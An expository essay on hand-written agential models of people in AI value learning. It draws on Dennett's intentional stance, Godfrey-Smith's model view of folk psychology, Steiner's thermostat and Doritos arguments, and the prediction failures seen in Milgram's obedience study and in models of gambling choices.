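# Simple hand-written models of people as agents, and the common sense they depend on

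## What it means to model a person as an agent

To model a person as an agent is to describe them as having wants and beliefs, and as choosing what to do based on both. People describe each other this way all the time, without training. The practice has become a technical subject partly because some AI researchers want to build machines that act on what people want, and such machines need a description of people that includes their wants.

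Suppose Anna gets up from her desk and walks to the kitchen. A physicist could in principle describe this as a very large number of atoms moving under physical law. A statistician with a log of the household's movements could describe it as the most likely event at that hour, because somebody goes from the study to the kitchen at about eleven on most weekday mornings. Anyone who lives with Anna would say that she wants milk in her coffee and thinks there is some in the fridge.

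All three descriptions can be true at once, but they differ in what else a person can work out from them. Suppose Anna's flatmate finished the milk an hour ago. The statistician's forecast stays the same unless the log covers milk. The flatmate can predict that Anna will walk to the kitchen anyway and be annoyed if she doesn't know, and that she will go to the shop or drink her coffee black if she does. The physicist could in principle predict this too, since Anna's knowing is presumably some state of her brain, but nobody could collect the data or do the calculations. Only the flatmate's description includes something a helper could act on, which is that Anna would like some milk.

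### The terms

Philosophers call the flatmate's kind of explanation folk psychology. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, takes it to be whatever underlies the human ability to describe, interpret and predict one another by attributing beliefs, desires, hopes and feelings. (The phrase has narrower senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) keeps it for a theory of behaviour, and uses "mindreading" for the ability itself.)

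An *agential model* represents a person as having goals and beliefs and choosing actions based on them. A *hand-written model* has a structure specified by its designers, including its parts, its rules and the options open to the person, though they may fit some of its numbers to data. A *learned predictor* is a model that its makers fit to records of behaviour and score only on how well it predicts. A hand-written model can be agential but doesn't have to be, since a programmer can write the rule "coffee at eleven" without representing any wants. A learned predictor might develop some internal stand-in for a want, even though its makers didn't require one.

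Ordinary people use both kinds of prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He may reason that she wants to be safe, believes that stopping is safest, and will therefore stop. Or he may just know that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that John does the latter, and that other philosophers have exaggerated how much people reason about beliefs and desires. If Hutto is right, folk psychology is most useful when the generalisation fails, for example when Betty has an injured child in the back seat and the road is empty.

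*Value learning* is the attempt to have an AI infer what people want, so that nobody has to write it all down. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, engineers can seldom specify objectives completely and correctly in the real world. One method of value learning is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward, a number that scores how well things are going. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. Given Anna's walk, it would look for a reward that made the walk worth taking, perhaps a high score for coffee with milk.

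Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. A walk to the kitchen is evidence of a want only if people tend to do what gets them what they want. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people pick better options more often than worse ones, but not always. These methods also need a particular way to represent wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that inverse reinforcement learning and the methods that train language models on human feedback both assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well. These methods therefore already contain a minimal model of people as agents. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review for designers of automated systems, distinguishes predicting people's decisions from interpreting them, and only interpreting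 them requires a model of what people want.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of why it is useful to describe things as having beliefs and desires. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asks how someone playing chess against a computer might predict the computer's next move.

The opponent could take the *physical stance* and work out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would be far too much work for a computer, but people often take the physical stance towards simpler things. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of a cook who knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The opponent could instead take the *design stance*, assume that the machine does what its makers built it to do, and follow the program through. This is how people predict when an alarm clock will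 ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The method fails when the clock is broken or in conditions it wasn't built for, such as extreme cold.

The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in that way. The only option left was the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the machine is rational and asking what the best move would be given its goals and information. For Dennett, the choice between stances is practical. With the same computer, an opponent would take the intentional stance, an engineer trying to improve it would take the design stance, and a person repairing it would take the physical stance.

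*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for people who work on AI safety, treats his stances as levels of abstraction, or coarser and finer descriptions of the same thing. The parts of a housekeeping robot are cogs and motors at the physical level; a processor and memory, or the buttons and menus its owner sees, at the design level; and beliefs, desires and goals at the intentional level.

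In *True Believers* Dennett explains how to apply the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. You assume that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, Anna put the milk back in the fridge at breakfast and she cares about her coffee, so you assume she believes there is milk in the fridge. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. If the milk is now gone, Anna still believes it is there because she saw it at breakfast and nobody has told her that it's gone.

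Dennett starts with a short list of desires (survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment) and adds desires for whatever the agent believes to be a means to those. An observer learns more specific desires from what the agent says. Nobody could work out that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy without hearing his order. Dennett assumes at first that the agent is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as the evidence requires.

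These rules are short because whoever applies them already knows a great deal, including which truths bear on Anna's interests. Dennett gives an example of one that normally wouldn't (the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers in a room), but he gives no procedure for sorting the rest. Human readers can sort them without a procedure, but a programmer would need one.

Dennett shows why the stance is useful by imagining a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She says that her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only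 after calculating a great many things, including how the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash. To an observer without the concepts of belief and desire, the human's success would look like magic.

The human forecast is coarse, so it would hold up even if the route home or the wine shop were different. But such forecasts lack detail. No one can use the intentional stance to predict a politician's exact words, though it may be quite clear which side she will take. In chess, it typically narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Dennett claims that the strategy works with people almost all the time, and he supports this with familiar examples rather than measurements.

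Dennett answers the worry that anything can be treated as an agent by pointing out that doing so doesn't always help us predict behaviour. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same problem can arise in value learning. "Anna went to the kitchen because she wanted to be in the kitchen" only attributes to Anna a desire chosen to fit what she did, so an inference method that stops there has learned nothing about her.

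Dennett argues that anyone is free to take the intentional stance or leave it, but its success or failure is an objective fact, so beliefs and desires do not exist only in the eye of the beholder. For example, there are countless ways to move one's fingers and voice to order 500 shares of General Motors, and the market responds to nearly all of them alike. A Martian who saw only particles would miss this real pattern. But Dennett concedes that where people contradict or deceive themselves, the stance gives no stable interpretation, and there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note in the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory that predates the essay's appearance in print, similarly argues that concepts like belief have meaning only inside approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand exact truth conditions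 for them in every possible state of the world. This limits what can be inferred about people's wants from their behaviour, because on some points they may have no definite wants.

### Four uses for a model of people

Dennett judges the intentional stance by its predictions, but *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building models in general. Most uses of models of people fall into four kinds.

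The most familiar use of these models is predicting what people will do. This includes several different tasks, and a model that can predict which patients will finish their antibiotics may be bad at predicting who will laugh at a joke. Another use is choosing good actions. Someone who asks a language model for a paragraph in the manner of a witty novelist wants a good paragraph, and doesn't much mind whether the novelist would have written it. People also want models that match how they already talk and think about one another. If they talk about "human values", they may want a model with a part that corresponds to that phrase, and value learning is mostly a search for such a model. Finally, models can help people understand how minds work, and even a model too sketchy to run on a computer can help a neuroscientist think.

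No model can be the best for all four. This is not a theorem, but the reason for it is simple enough: designers with limited data and computing power have to decide what to keep, and the four uses reward keeping different things. A complete physical description of Anna would be unbeatable at prediction if anyone could use it, and it has no component labelled "wants milk". (Whether prediction is even the right test for a model meant to help people is a further question.)

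*How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) describes an attempt to model humans on their own terms, with their associations, rules of thumb and verbal reasoning about the future, rather than as ideal agents with defects. Charlie Steiner found that the models he had in mind were too fine-grained to contain any basic object that was "the values". He compares judgements of what is good to judgements of what counts as a heap, which shift with context and follow no explicit definition. Steiner reports that he later got a better idea of how to understand humans, and that the key was the intentional stance. He says it was still not much clearer to him how to turn such an understanding into plans for a powerful AI.

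### A model and its construal

A coarse description of a person in terms of wants may be the right one for some purposes, even if it is wrong about what goes on inside people's heads. To account for this, Godfrey-Smith proposes that folk psychology is more like a model in the sense that some scientists use, a hypothetical structure that people build to compare with something real. Philosophers have mostly treated it as a theory, which makes true or false claims about the world.

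Godfrey-Smith's example from science is the one-locus model of natural selection, a family of idealised scenarios that biologists assemble from genotypes, fitness values and assumptions about mating. A biologist can explore such a scenario without claiming that any actual population is like it. When she applies it to a population, she may adopt a view of how the model resembles its target, which Godfrey-Smith calls a *construal*, but she can also use the model without settling much of that question. Two scientists can also construe the same model of the same target differently, if one treats it only as a way to get predictions from inputs and the other thinks it accurately describes the underlying mechanism.

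On this view, the core of the folk-psychological model includes the difference between beliefs and desires, the idea that information comes in through the senses and behaviour comes out, and the way actions depend on perceptions, memories, goals and temptations. More elaborate versions change the model's structure, for instance by adding degrees of belief where the core has only belief and its absence. A construal is how someone takes the structure to match a person, and it can change while the structure stays the same. Drivers on a freeway who wonder whether the man ahead wants to turn left need only a prediction, so a weak construal is enough. People in a court who use the same model to ask whether a defendant feared for his life when he fired want to know the actual inner causes. Godfrey-Smith says that folk psychology itself is committed to nothing.

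A model can be useful without being accurate in every respect, provided that it resembles its target in the respects its user relies on. Anna's flatmate, deciding whether to buy milk, needs only a correct forecast of what Anna will do. For a machine to help Anna, "wants milk" must also correspond to something about her, such as what she would be glad to find in the fridge. The rest of the model can be quite wrong. It may, for example, describe her as weighing up her options when she actually walked to the kitchen out of habit. Godfrey-Smith's account allows for this, since a user may take many features of the model to have counterparts in the person, or only a few.

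This freedom can make a model untestable. If the model alone contains no claims, no observation can count against it until somebody says how they construe it, and a designer who never does so can explain away any failure. Godfrey-Smith allows that the likeness between everyday thinking and scientific modelling may be loose, and he accepts the philosopher Daniel Stoljar's point that people could put a theory to many different uses while its claims kept one definite meaning. But a programmer who deliberately builds a model of a person has a model in Godfrey-Smith's sense, whatever the truth about everyday thinking, and anyone who wants to test that model will have to ask how the programmer construes it.

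There are two established accounts of how people predict each other in everyday life. According to the theory-theory, they apply a theory of how minds work. In the simulation account, they apply their own reasoning to the other person's situation and use the result as their prediction. Godfrey-Smith presents his view as a modification of the theory-theory, and adds that people could fill in parts of the model by simulation.

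Whichever is right, people use a great deal of knowledge when they model someone as an agent, and a programmer has to put some of it into the machine. That suggests three questions about any hand-written model of a person: what did its designers write by hand, what did common sense supply, and what was the model good for? In Anna's case, the hand-written part is just one want, one belief, and a rule that she does what she thinks will get her what she wants. Common sense supplied the rest, including that milk goes in coffee, that she remembers breakfast, and that her realistic options if the milk has run out are going to the shop or drinking her coffee black. The model is useful for deciding whether to buy milk, but not for designing her shoes.

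## The thermostat and the snack eater: why a model that predicts worse may be the one needed

A simple thermostat has one temperature sensor, one set point, and one output that turns on the furnace when the sensor reads below the set point. Its owner might say that it wants the house to be at 20 degrees, and on an ordinary day this predicts what it will do. But if somebody blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs, an agent that wanted the whole house warm would do something about them. The thermostat heats the downstairs to 20 degrees and switches off the furnace, as if it had wanted only the downstairs to be warm.

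Charlie Steiner used this example in 2019 to argue that it is a mistake to ask which of the two the thermostat really wants. Each description is a convenient way to predict the thermostat in some range of environments. The owner can revise her description to cover the blocked vents, and again when someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, but each revision replaces some of the talk of warmth with details of the wiring. Eventually she arrives at something like "it wants to raise its output signal when the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial", and she might as well drop the word "wants" and use physics.

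Steiner thinks people are like this too, and uses himself as the example. In the environment where humans evolved, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos are added to that environment, he eats the Doritos. To predict both, an observer has to say that he wants to eat things that taste good. If somebody then pumps heroin into his brain, he will behave like someone who wants more heroin, and an observer can predict this by describing his anatomy and chemistry instead of his tastes.

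Each of these repairs makes more predictions come out right, but it also changes what a helper who relies on the model would do. With the first description she would bring Charlie fruit, and with the second she would fill his kitchen with crisps. The third describes receptors and doses, so it gives her no reason to bring him anything, unless she takes it as a description of what he wants and brings heroin. Steiner thinks the fruit model failed because somebody used it outside the range where it works. He doesn't claim that Charlie truly wanted fruit, and he thinks no level of idealisation is the one that captures true values.

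The comparison with the thermostat is a little unfair to people. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recounts how Dennett imagined improving a thermostat. A simple one attached to a water tank would regulate the water level, so its "belief" that the room is cold is hardly about rooms. It would be much harder to reinterpret in this way if it had several ways to sense temperature, then general vision and more things it could do. A thermostat that could see the vents and call a plumber would keep the whole house warm, and its owner could still predict its behavior from what it wants.

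People are far more flexible than even that thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of wants is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat does the same thing every time, so saying it wants something unifies nothing. A fruit lover who walks to the market, climbs a tree and swaps eggs for apples has done three things with little in common except that each is a way of getting fruit. The rule therefore allows talk of people's wants, but it doesn't settle the Doritos case, because "wants fruit" and "wants tasty food" both unify many episodes and give different predictions only once Doritos are available.

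### How training for prediction can lose the want

Steiner made this into an argument about machine learning in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), which discusses Armstrong's plan for value learning. Designers with plenty of data and computing power might train a model to predict people as accurately as possible, then look inside it for the part that represents what people want.

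Steiner thinks they may not find one. In his view, wants appear only at certain levels of description, coarser than biology but finer than the statistics of whole populations. A table of how much milk Anna's city buys leaves out her wanting milk, just as a complete physical description of her does. The designers' score rewards only accuracy, so training pushes the model towards a finer description whenever that description predicts better and the model has the resources to use it. Once the model describes the world in units that people don't use, its designers can't identify any component as the want. The model will also extend what it has learned to new cases in ways that people wouldn't.

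The conclusion is that a good predictor *need not* contain wants, which is weaker than saying it can't. Steiner's argument concerns the limit of large resources, and he allows that there may be some way to "cheat" in practice. He applied the argument even to a model that also learns from human text, so language models are an obvious test of it.

If you drop a sugar cube into water containing *E. coli*, the bacteria try to swim towards the sugar, and it is natural to say that they want it. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth points out that biologists model *E. coli* as simple dynamical systems, occasionally with some feedback loops. Perhaps someone will find a way to recover a goal or a model of the world from those low-level dynamics, but biologists don't have one now, even when they can model how the bacterium works.

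A commenter on Steiner's piece objected that his own values were not separate from biology or population statistics, since he wants a healthy body and a large population of happy people. He thought it would be even better if an AI understood the level below his values and could express them in lower-level terms. Steiner answered that "healthy" is a coarse word that doesn't specify the state of cell organelles or of every organ. With present technology, a person who wants to be healthy and a person who wants their organs kept in a certain condition will ask their doctor for much the same things. With better technology, the first might be content to become a cyborg, while the second might refuse. A translation into lower-level terms could therefore match everything a person has asked for so far and still misrepresent what they want.

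### Why the strawberry and the gym change too

Designers might try to get round this by adding a special rule. The machine would model the world in whatever way predicts best, which Steiner calls its *native ontology*, but the rule would make it treat the objects that are people as agents with desires.

Steiner rejects this because a want has an object. Suppose you want to eat a strawberry. Someone who understands this in the everyday way thinks of the strawberry as something people can pick, buy and eat, and of eating as something people do on purpose. She doesn't combine a model of you as an agent with a model of the strawberry as a mass of cells and sugars. The psychologist James Gibson called such possibilities for action *affordances*. A door affords opening or locking to most people, and it may also afford an experienced thief ways of getting past the lock.

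*The AI is the model*, another of Steiner's essays, gives the example of Charlie wanting to go to the gym. His want exists only in a description that contains "Charlie", "go" and "gym" at compatible levels of abstraction, and it can't be reduced to a particular arrangement of atoms. Steiner's phrase for this is "abstraction is contagious". If the gym moves across the road and buys new machines, Charlie still wants to go there, though hardly an atom is the same. If the gym closes and a furniture shop takes over the building, most of the atoms stay where they were, but his want doesn't carry over to the shop. A machine that represents the gym only as a physical structure would conclude that Charlie wants to go to the furniture shop rather than the relocated gym.

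Steiner compares the result to an *umwelt*, a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll for the world as one kind of organism models it. A tick's umwelt is mostly things to climb and warm-blooded mammals, which it detects by smell and temperature. To represent one person's wants, a machine needs something like that person's whole umwelt.

This makes it harder to separate values from the model of people. Steiner had hoped to extract something like a utility function and give it to a planner that knew nothing else about people. He now thinks that a machine with a complete understanding of humans might write such a function, but that it would have to score entire histories of the world, because people care about duration and change as well as outcomes. That function would be far too large to build or use, so the planner would have to keep using the coarse model of people and gyms to determine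 how to classify things.

The same problem affects where a machine looks for a person in its data. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to help a human whose reward it has to infer. The method assumes that an agent produced the behaviour the machine observes. But everything in front of a camera, and much else, contributes to what it records. Steiner points out that when a machine can model a large part of the world, nothing guarantees that the part it treats as its partner will correspond to a human.

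### What a simple pattern costs and what it saves

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains why a sensible predictor might choose the everyday model, which so far has looked like a poor predictor with a useful part. He used a computer to print frames of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones so that the rows line up into bars. He added random noise, more to some frames than to others. You can send someone a frame by listing all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, even if nobody has thought of that description.

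The arithmetic is easier with 1,000 cells. Suppose that a program prints a regular pattern and then flips each cell with a probability of 10 per cent. Someone who knows only the pattern will be right about 900 cells or so. To make a perfect copy, she also needs to know which cells are exceptions. Simply listing their positions would save nothing, because each position takes about 10 bits and there are about 100 of them. But there are better codes, and the shortest possible record of the exceptions takes on average

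1,000 × (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 469 bits,

plus a few bits to describe the pattern. The cell-by-cell copy takes 1,000 bits. With 50 per cent noise the formula also gives 1,000 bits, and there is no longer any pattern to find.

Most of the bits needed for a perfect prediction therefore go to the last 100 cells. Whether those cells are worth 469 bits depends on what the prediction is for. Dennett describes two bettors, Jones and Brown. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for its errors. Brown has found some further order in what Jones calls noise, and so makes fewer mistakes but has to work much harder for each prediction. Suppose that each bet wins or loses one pound, and that Jones is right 90 per cent of the time and Brown 95 per cent. Jones makes 80p a bet on average and Brown 90p. If Jones can place three bets while Brown works out two, Jones earns an average of £2.40 in that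 time to Brown's £1.80.

Dennett thinks folk psychology is a trade-off of this kind. It is easy to predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, and hopeless to do it by tracing photons to his eyes and signals along his nerves. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so superior that everyone would stop explaining people by their beliefs and desires, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett grants that finer descriptions will eventually predict more of the noise, but says they may take too much work to be attractive. That is a good argument for people, who have to predict one another quickly and with one brain each, but a weaker one for a machine whose designers give it enormous resources and score it only on accuracy.

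Dennett also mentions using patterns to remove noise, which has nothing to do with saving effort. He prints a sentence full of misspellings and asks what a copy editor would do to it. A model that predicted every misspelling would predict the manuscript better, but the editor needs the sentence that the writer meant. Likewise, someone restoring the damaged frame of 1,000 cells needs the plain pattern, and the 100 or so cells that it gets wrong are the ones she has to repair. This is the clearest sense in which a model that predicts worse may be the one needed. If Charlie eats Doritos by mistake, as a writer misspells a word, a helper needs a model that doesn't treat eating them as something he wants.

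A description that gives the pattern and then lists the exceptions predicts every cell while still showing which cells fit the pattern. A cell-by-cell copy is equally accurate but loses that distinction. Both get the same accuracy score, so designers who use only that score have no reason to expect to get the description they need.

But somebody has to decide what counts as a misprint, and Dennett doesn't think the data always settle this. He imagines Brown and Jones interpreting the same woman, Ella. Both are reliable over the long run, but they disagree about particular cases, including whether she will order the steak or the lobster and, in his gravest example, whether she will kill herself. When one of them gets a case wrong, he puts it down to noise. Dennett accepts that observers can refute some interpretations outright. He also thinks that two could survive indefinitely, with no deeper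 fact to show which one describes her real beliefs. For a bettor this is tolerable. It is much worse for someone who is trying to help Ella, because the two interpretations may call for different help. (Stuart Armstrong, whose agenda Steiner was discussing, has a formal result about how little behaviour alone can settle here.)

### Would an efficient model contain wants anyway?

Even the largest machines have limited memory and computing power. Perhaps a machine that had to predict people using little of either would arrive at the idea of wants for the same reason people did. One existing way to encourage this economy is *regularisation*, in which designers add a penalty during training that steers the model towards simpler solutions, often improving its predictions on new data. Steiner thought regularisation was worth trying but doubted it would be enough.

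One reason for doubt is that a preference for short descriptions doesn't favour any fixed level of detail. Suppose that it takes 20 bits to describe a simple pattern with 10 per cent exceptions, and 100 bits to describe a more elaborate one with 5 per cent exceptions. For 100 cells, the simple pattern and its exceptions take about 67 bits, and the elaborate one and its exceptions take about 129. For 1,000 cells, the totals are about 489 and 386. The elaborate pattern gives the shorter description once there are more than about 440 cells. Similarly, as more data is collected about the same person, a more detailed pattern will often give the shorter description of their behaviour.

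Steiner's own reason is historical. People may well use the intentional stance because it is efficient, but they have used different psychological models at different times, so efficiency must allow at least that much variation. He wants a machine to copy the way people model one another, and a machine that looked for its own efficient model of humans might find an inhuman one.

Others have argued over whether some concepts are so useful that almost any learner would find them. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a tentative reply to a later piece by Steiner, proposes that a concept is more natural the more strongly it tends to be favoured by methods that can learn our universe efficiently. *Abstractions are not Natural* counters that the concepts a system forms depend greatly on what it can sense. A system whose sensors don't register blue won't form the concept of blue, because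 of its sensors rather than anything about the world.

Even if agency is a very natural concept in this sense, Steiner would still have a problem. Many kinds of learners might come to represent people as pursuing things. But Charlie is an agent whether he wants fruit or whatever tastes good, so the learners would still have to choose between those two models of him.

### Kasparov, and people who write about thermostats

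In the discussion of Steiner's thermostat, one commenter used chess to defend the intentional stance. You can be confident that Garry Kasparov will beat a randomly chosen player. To predict this by simulating his thinking step by step, you would need to be as good at chess as he is. But if you assume that he wants to win and is very good at chess, you can predict the result even if you can't predict a single move. The stance often lets a weak predictor foresee what a strong agent will achieve.

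Dennett's essay gives an even purer example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule, so anyone can in principle predict them perfectly. You could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. To predict its next move, you could follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or you could look for a good chess move. The coarse description of it as a chess player is therefore useful even if you know its physics perfectly.

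Neither example shows that training a model to predict will make it represent the wants a helper needs to know about. The commenter admitted that statistics could also forecast Kasparov's win, presumably from the results of past games, and a table of results doesn't represent wants. The goal in chess is also known in advance, so nobody has to infer from Kasparov's moves that he is trying to win. If he were playing a friend's small child, it would take some knowledge of people to guess that he might not be. The chess example does show that representing wants can make prediction possible with fewer resources than any other method, so a predictor with limited resources has some reason to represent them.

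The same commenter had a stranger objection, that some models of people fail to predict the existence of people who make models. If humans were complicated thermostats that followed a flowchart, it would be surprising for one of them to write an essay saying so. People who only responded to stimuli wouldn't spontaneously write a book about control theory. The commenter suggested that a model rich enough to predict its own invention will treat at least some humans as agents.

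This is a real difficulty for crude mechanical models, and Steiner answered with richer ones. The first was a complete microscopic simulation, which would reproduce the essay without using any concept of agency. The commenter accepted that something with enough computing power could do this, but insisted that a human could never use physics to predict the invention of physics. Steiner's second, less extravagant answer was that a model might have psychological parts, none of which is a want. Several parts would together produce wanting, reinforcing one another in some contexts and conflicting in others. Such a model could still predict everything that people say about their wants.

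Another commenter objected that humans, unlike thermostats, can examine their own desires, and that a good model of what people want must include this ability. Steiner mostly agreed, but added that introspection is good at producing talk and much less good at producing a complete ranking of possible states of the world. Charlie can say that he'd rather be someone who eats fruit, which his snacking doesn't reveal. A helper should use this evidence, but she still has to decide how far to believe him, because people also say things about themselves to protect their self-image.

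### Generalisation and new situations

The commenter who wanted his healthy body also had a simpler objection, that all of Steiner's worries seemed to be about generalisation, or how a system extends what it has learned to cases it hasn't seen. He argued that everyone in machine learning already works on that and any very capable AI will need to be good at it, so he asked why human values should be treated as a special problem. He suggested that the system find every reasonable way of generalising from its data, construct examples where these give different answers, and ask people about those examples until few candidates remained.

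Steiner replied that "generalise well" can mean at least three things. It can mean giving right answers to new questions similar to the old ones, as when a classifier sorts new photographs much like those it learned from. It can mean coping with a wider range of cases, as when a system that has learned to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary can also convert 33. Or it can mean doing better than flawed examples, as when a system trained on human play of Atari games learns to play better than the humans did. Steiner noted that systems of this last kind usually contained a model of the human player written by hand. Progress on the first kind of generalisation does not automatically bring progress on the other two.

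He also argued that training data alone never determine how to generalise beyond them. The extra information has to come from the model or the training procedure, and ultimately from people who know what they are looking for. For example, *dropout*, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, improves image recognition because the boundaries between categories of image are fairly smooth. The commenter answered that a system could bring such knowledge from other tasks, and that children generalise from few examples without anyone designing them for it. He added that nobody had yet needed special methods for learning preferences, so perhaps learning them wasn't a different kind of problem.

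The commenter is right that this is generalisation, and his procedure would help. "Wants fruit" and "wants tasty food" fit Charlie's data from before there were any Doritos equally well, and the system could find where they disagree and ask him about it. But it would have to choose a question, such as "Would you eat these?" or "Would you be glad to have eaten these?" The two may well get different answers, and choosing between them already depends on what the designers mean by a want. Steiner also worried that people give hasty and contradictory answers when asked about situations remote from their experience. The commenter fairly pointed out that this was a new objection, and it also applies to any method of learning values from people, including Steiner's.

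In the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a related doubt about arguments that an AI will do something catastrophic in circumstances nobody has seen before. If calling the system an agent means only that the intentional stance predicts it reliably, then all the evidence for this comes from circumstances people have already observed, and Shah questioned why the predictions should hold in new ones. jbkjr, who wrote the post, replied that you can demand a model of the system's beliefs and goals that also works in new situations, but that you will need further assumptions about how the system thinks and learns, and Shah agreed.

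Humans also rely on much more than the rule that people do what they think will get them what they want. Anna's flatmate can predict how Anna will behave in a shop that neither of them has visited because she also knows how hunger, boredom and embarrassment work, mostly from being human. A machine with only the rule would lack this knowledge, so we would not have the same reason to trust its predictions in the new shop, and the Doritos case shows how they could go wrong.

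Steiner drew the practical lesson that a machine which learns anything about human values will be learning to tell a certain sort of story about humans, and may have to learn from humans how they tell it. His later essay *Goodhart: Endgame* concludes that the task is to do value learning without needing true values at all. He challenges anyone with a favourite procedure for detecting values to state exactly how it models humans, explain why that way of modelling them is good, and compare it with reasonable alternatives.

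## Gambles and Milgram's obedience study: how well simple models of people predict

Steiner assumes that the everyday model of people predicts them worse than a good learned predictor would. In a few settings, psychologists have measured how badly simple models do, and the errors range from slight to disastrous.

### Forecasts of obedience

The most famous failure of prediction involves Stanley Milgram's obedience study, which began at Yale in 1961. Each subject played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. As the voltage rose, he protested, banged on the wall and finally fell silent. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to go on with four set phrases, used in turn, and ended the session only if he still refused after the fourth.

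Milgram asked 14 psychology students beforehand how 100 people in the teacher's role would behave. The highest guess was that three would go to 450 volts, and the average was 1.2. Forty psychiatrists expected about one in a thousand to do so. Of the 40 actual subjects, 26, or 65 per cent, gave the maximum shock, and nobody stopped before 300 volts.

One common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the predicted and actual proportions. The students' average prediction has a score of (0.012 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.41, where zero is perfect. Somebody who knew nothing about people and guessed one half would have scored about 0.02.

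The students presumably reasoned, much as Anna's flatmate does, that the teacher would stop because he didn't want to hurt a stranger and believed the shocks hurt. They seem to have been right about a lot of this. Subjects sweated, trembled and stuttered, and every one of them broke off at least once to question the experiment. The students' mistake was to infer from what the teacher wanted that he would stop. A statistician who had watched these 40 subjects would predict the next one far better than the students did, but a helper who concluded from the statistician's figures that most people want to electrocute strangers would be badly wrong.

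The result is easy to explain afterwards in terms of beliefs and wants. The economist Robert Shiller suggests that people have learned to trust experts who tell them something is all right. Milgram thought that an obedient person comes to see himself as the instrument of somebody else's wishes, and so no longer feels responsible. Either may be true, but an explanation that people think of only after they know the result isn't a successful prediction.

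The psychologist Gina Perry went through Milgram's records and concluded in 2012 that he had manipulated his results. By her account, only half the subjects fully believed the set-up was real, and 66 per cent of those disobeyed. This would partly excuse the forecasters, who assumed that the teacher believed in the shocks. But even by her figures, 34 per cent of the believers obeyed, nearly 30 times the average the students predicted. Nestar Russell and John Picard replied to Perry that researchers in many countries had run well over twenty replications and variations, most of which supported the original findings. Thomas Blass compared such studies and found obedience rates from 28 to 91 per cent, averaging 61 per cent in the United States and 66 per cent elsewhere.

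Obedience also fell to 40 per cent when teacher and learner sat in the same room. People using common sense would probably have predicted the direction of that change, even though their estimates of the level were so wrong. Milgram's result is also a poor guide to how often everyday psychology fails, because people remember it for being surprising. Journals would not publish a routine success, such as the prediction that customers who order coffee usually want it.

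### One gamble in numbers

Choices between gambles are a fairer test, because researchers can write thousands of them and specify exactly what a person can win or lose in each.

Suppose somebody offers Anna a bet with a 5 per cent chance of winning £300 and a 95 per cent chance of losing £10. She can also refuse and keep her money. The simplest theory is that people choose whichever option has the higher *expected value*, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability:

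0.05 × 300 − 0.95 × 10 = £5.50.

Refusing is worth nothing, so she should accept. *Expected utility theory* replaces each payoff *x* with a subjective value *u*(*x*), since a second £100 usually matters less to people than the first. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size. It also replaces each probability *p* with a weight π(*p*), because people often treat small probabilities as if they were larger. The value of a gamble is then

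V = Σ *u*(*x*) π(*p*).

Suppose winning £300 feels to Anna like gaining 200, and losing £10 feels like losing 20. With the true probabilities, the bet is worth 0.05 × 200 − 0.95 × 20 = −9, so she refuses. If she also treats 5 per cent as 10 and 95 per cent as 90, it is worth 0.10 × 200 − 0.90 × 20 = +2, so she accepts, but only just. Slightly different figures would reverse her choice, which is why researchers have to fit the curves *u* and π to data.

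People with the same options don't all choose alike, so a useful model predicts what proportion will accept. The usual formula is a version of noisy rationality. When refusing is worth zero, the proportion who accept is

*e*^(ηV) / (*e*^(ηV) + 1),

where η measures how reliably people pick the better option. With η = 0.1, a bet worth 2 attracts 55 per cent of people and a bet worth 5.5 attracts 63 per cent.

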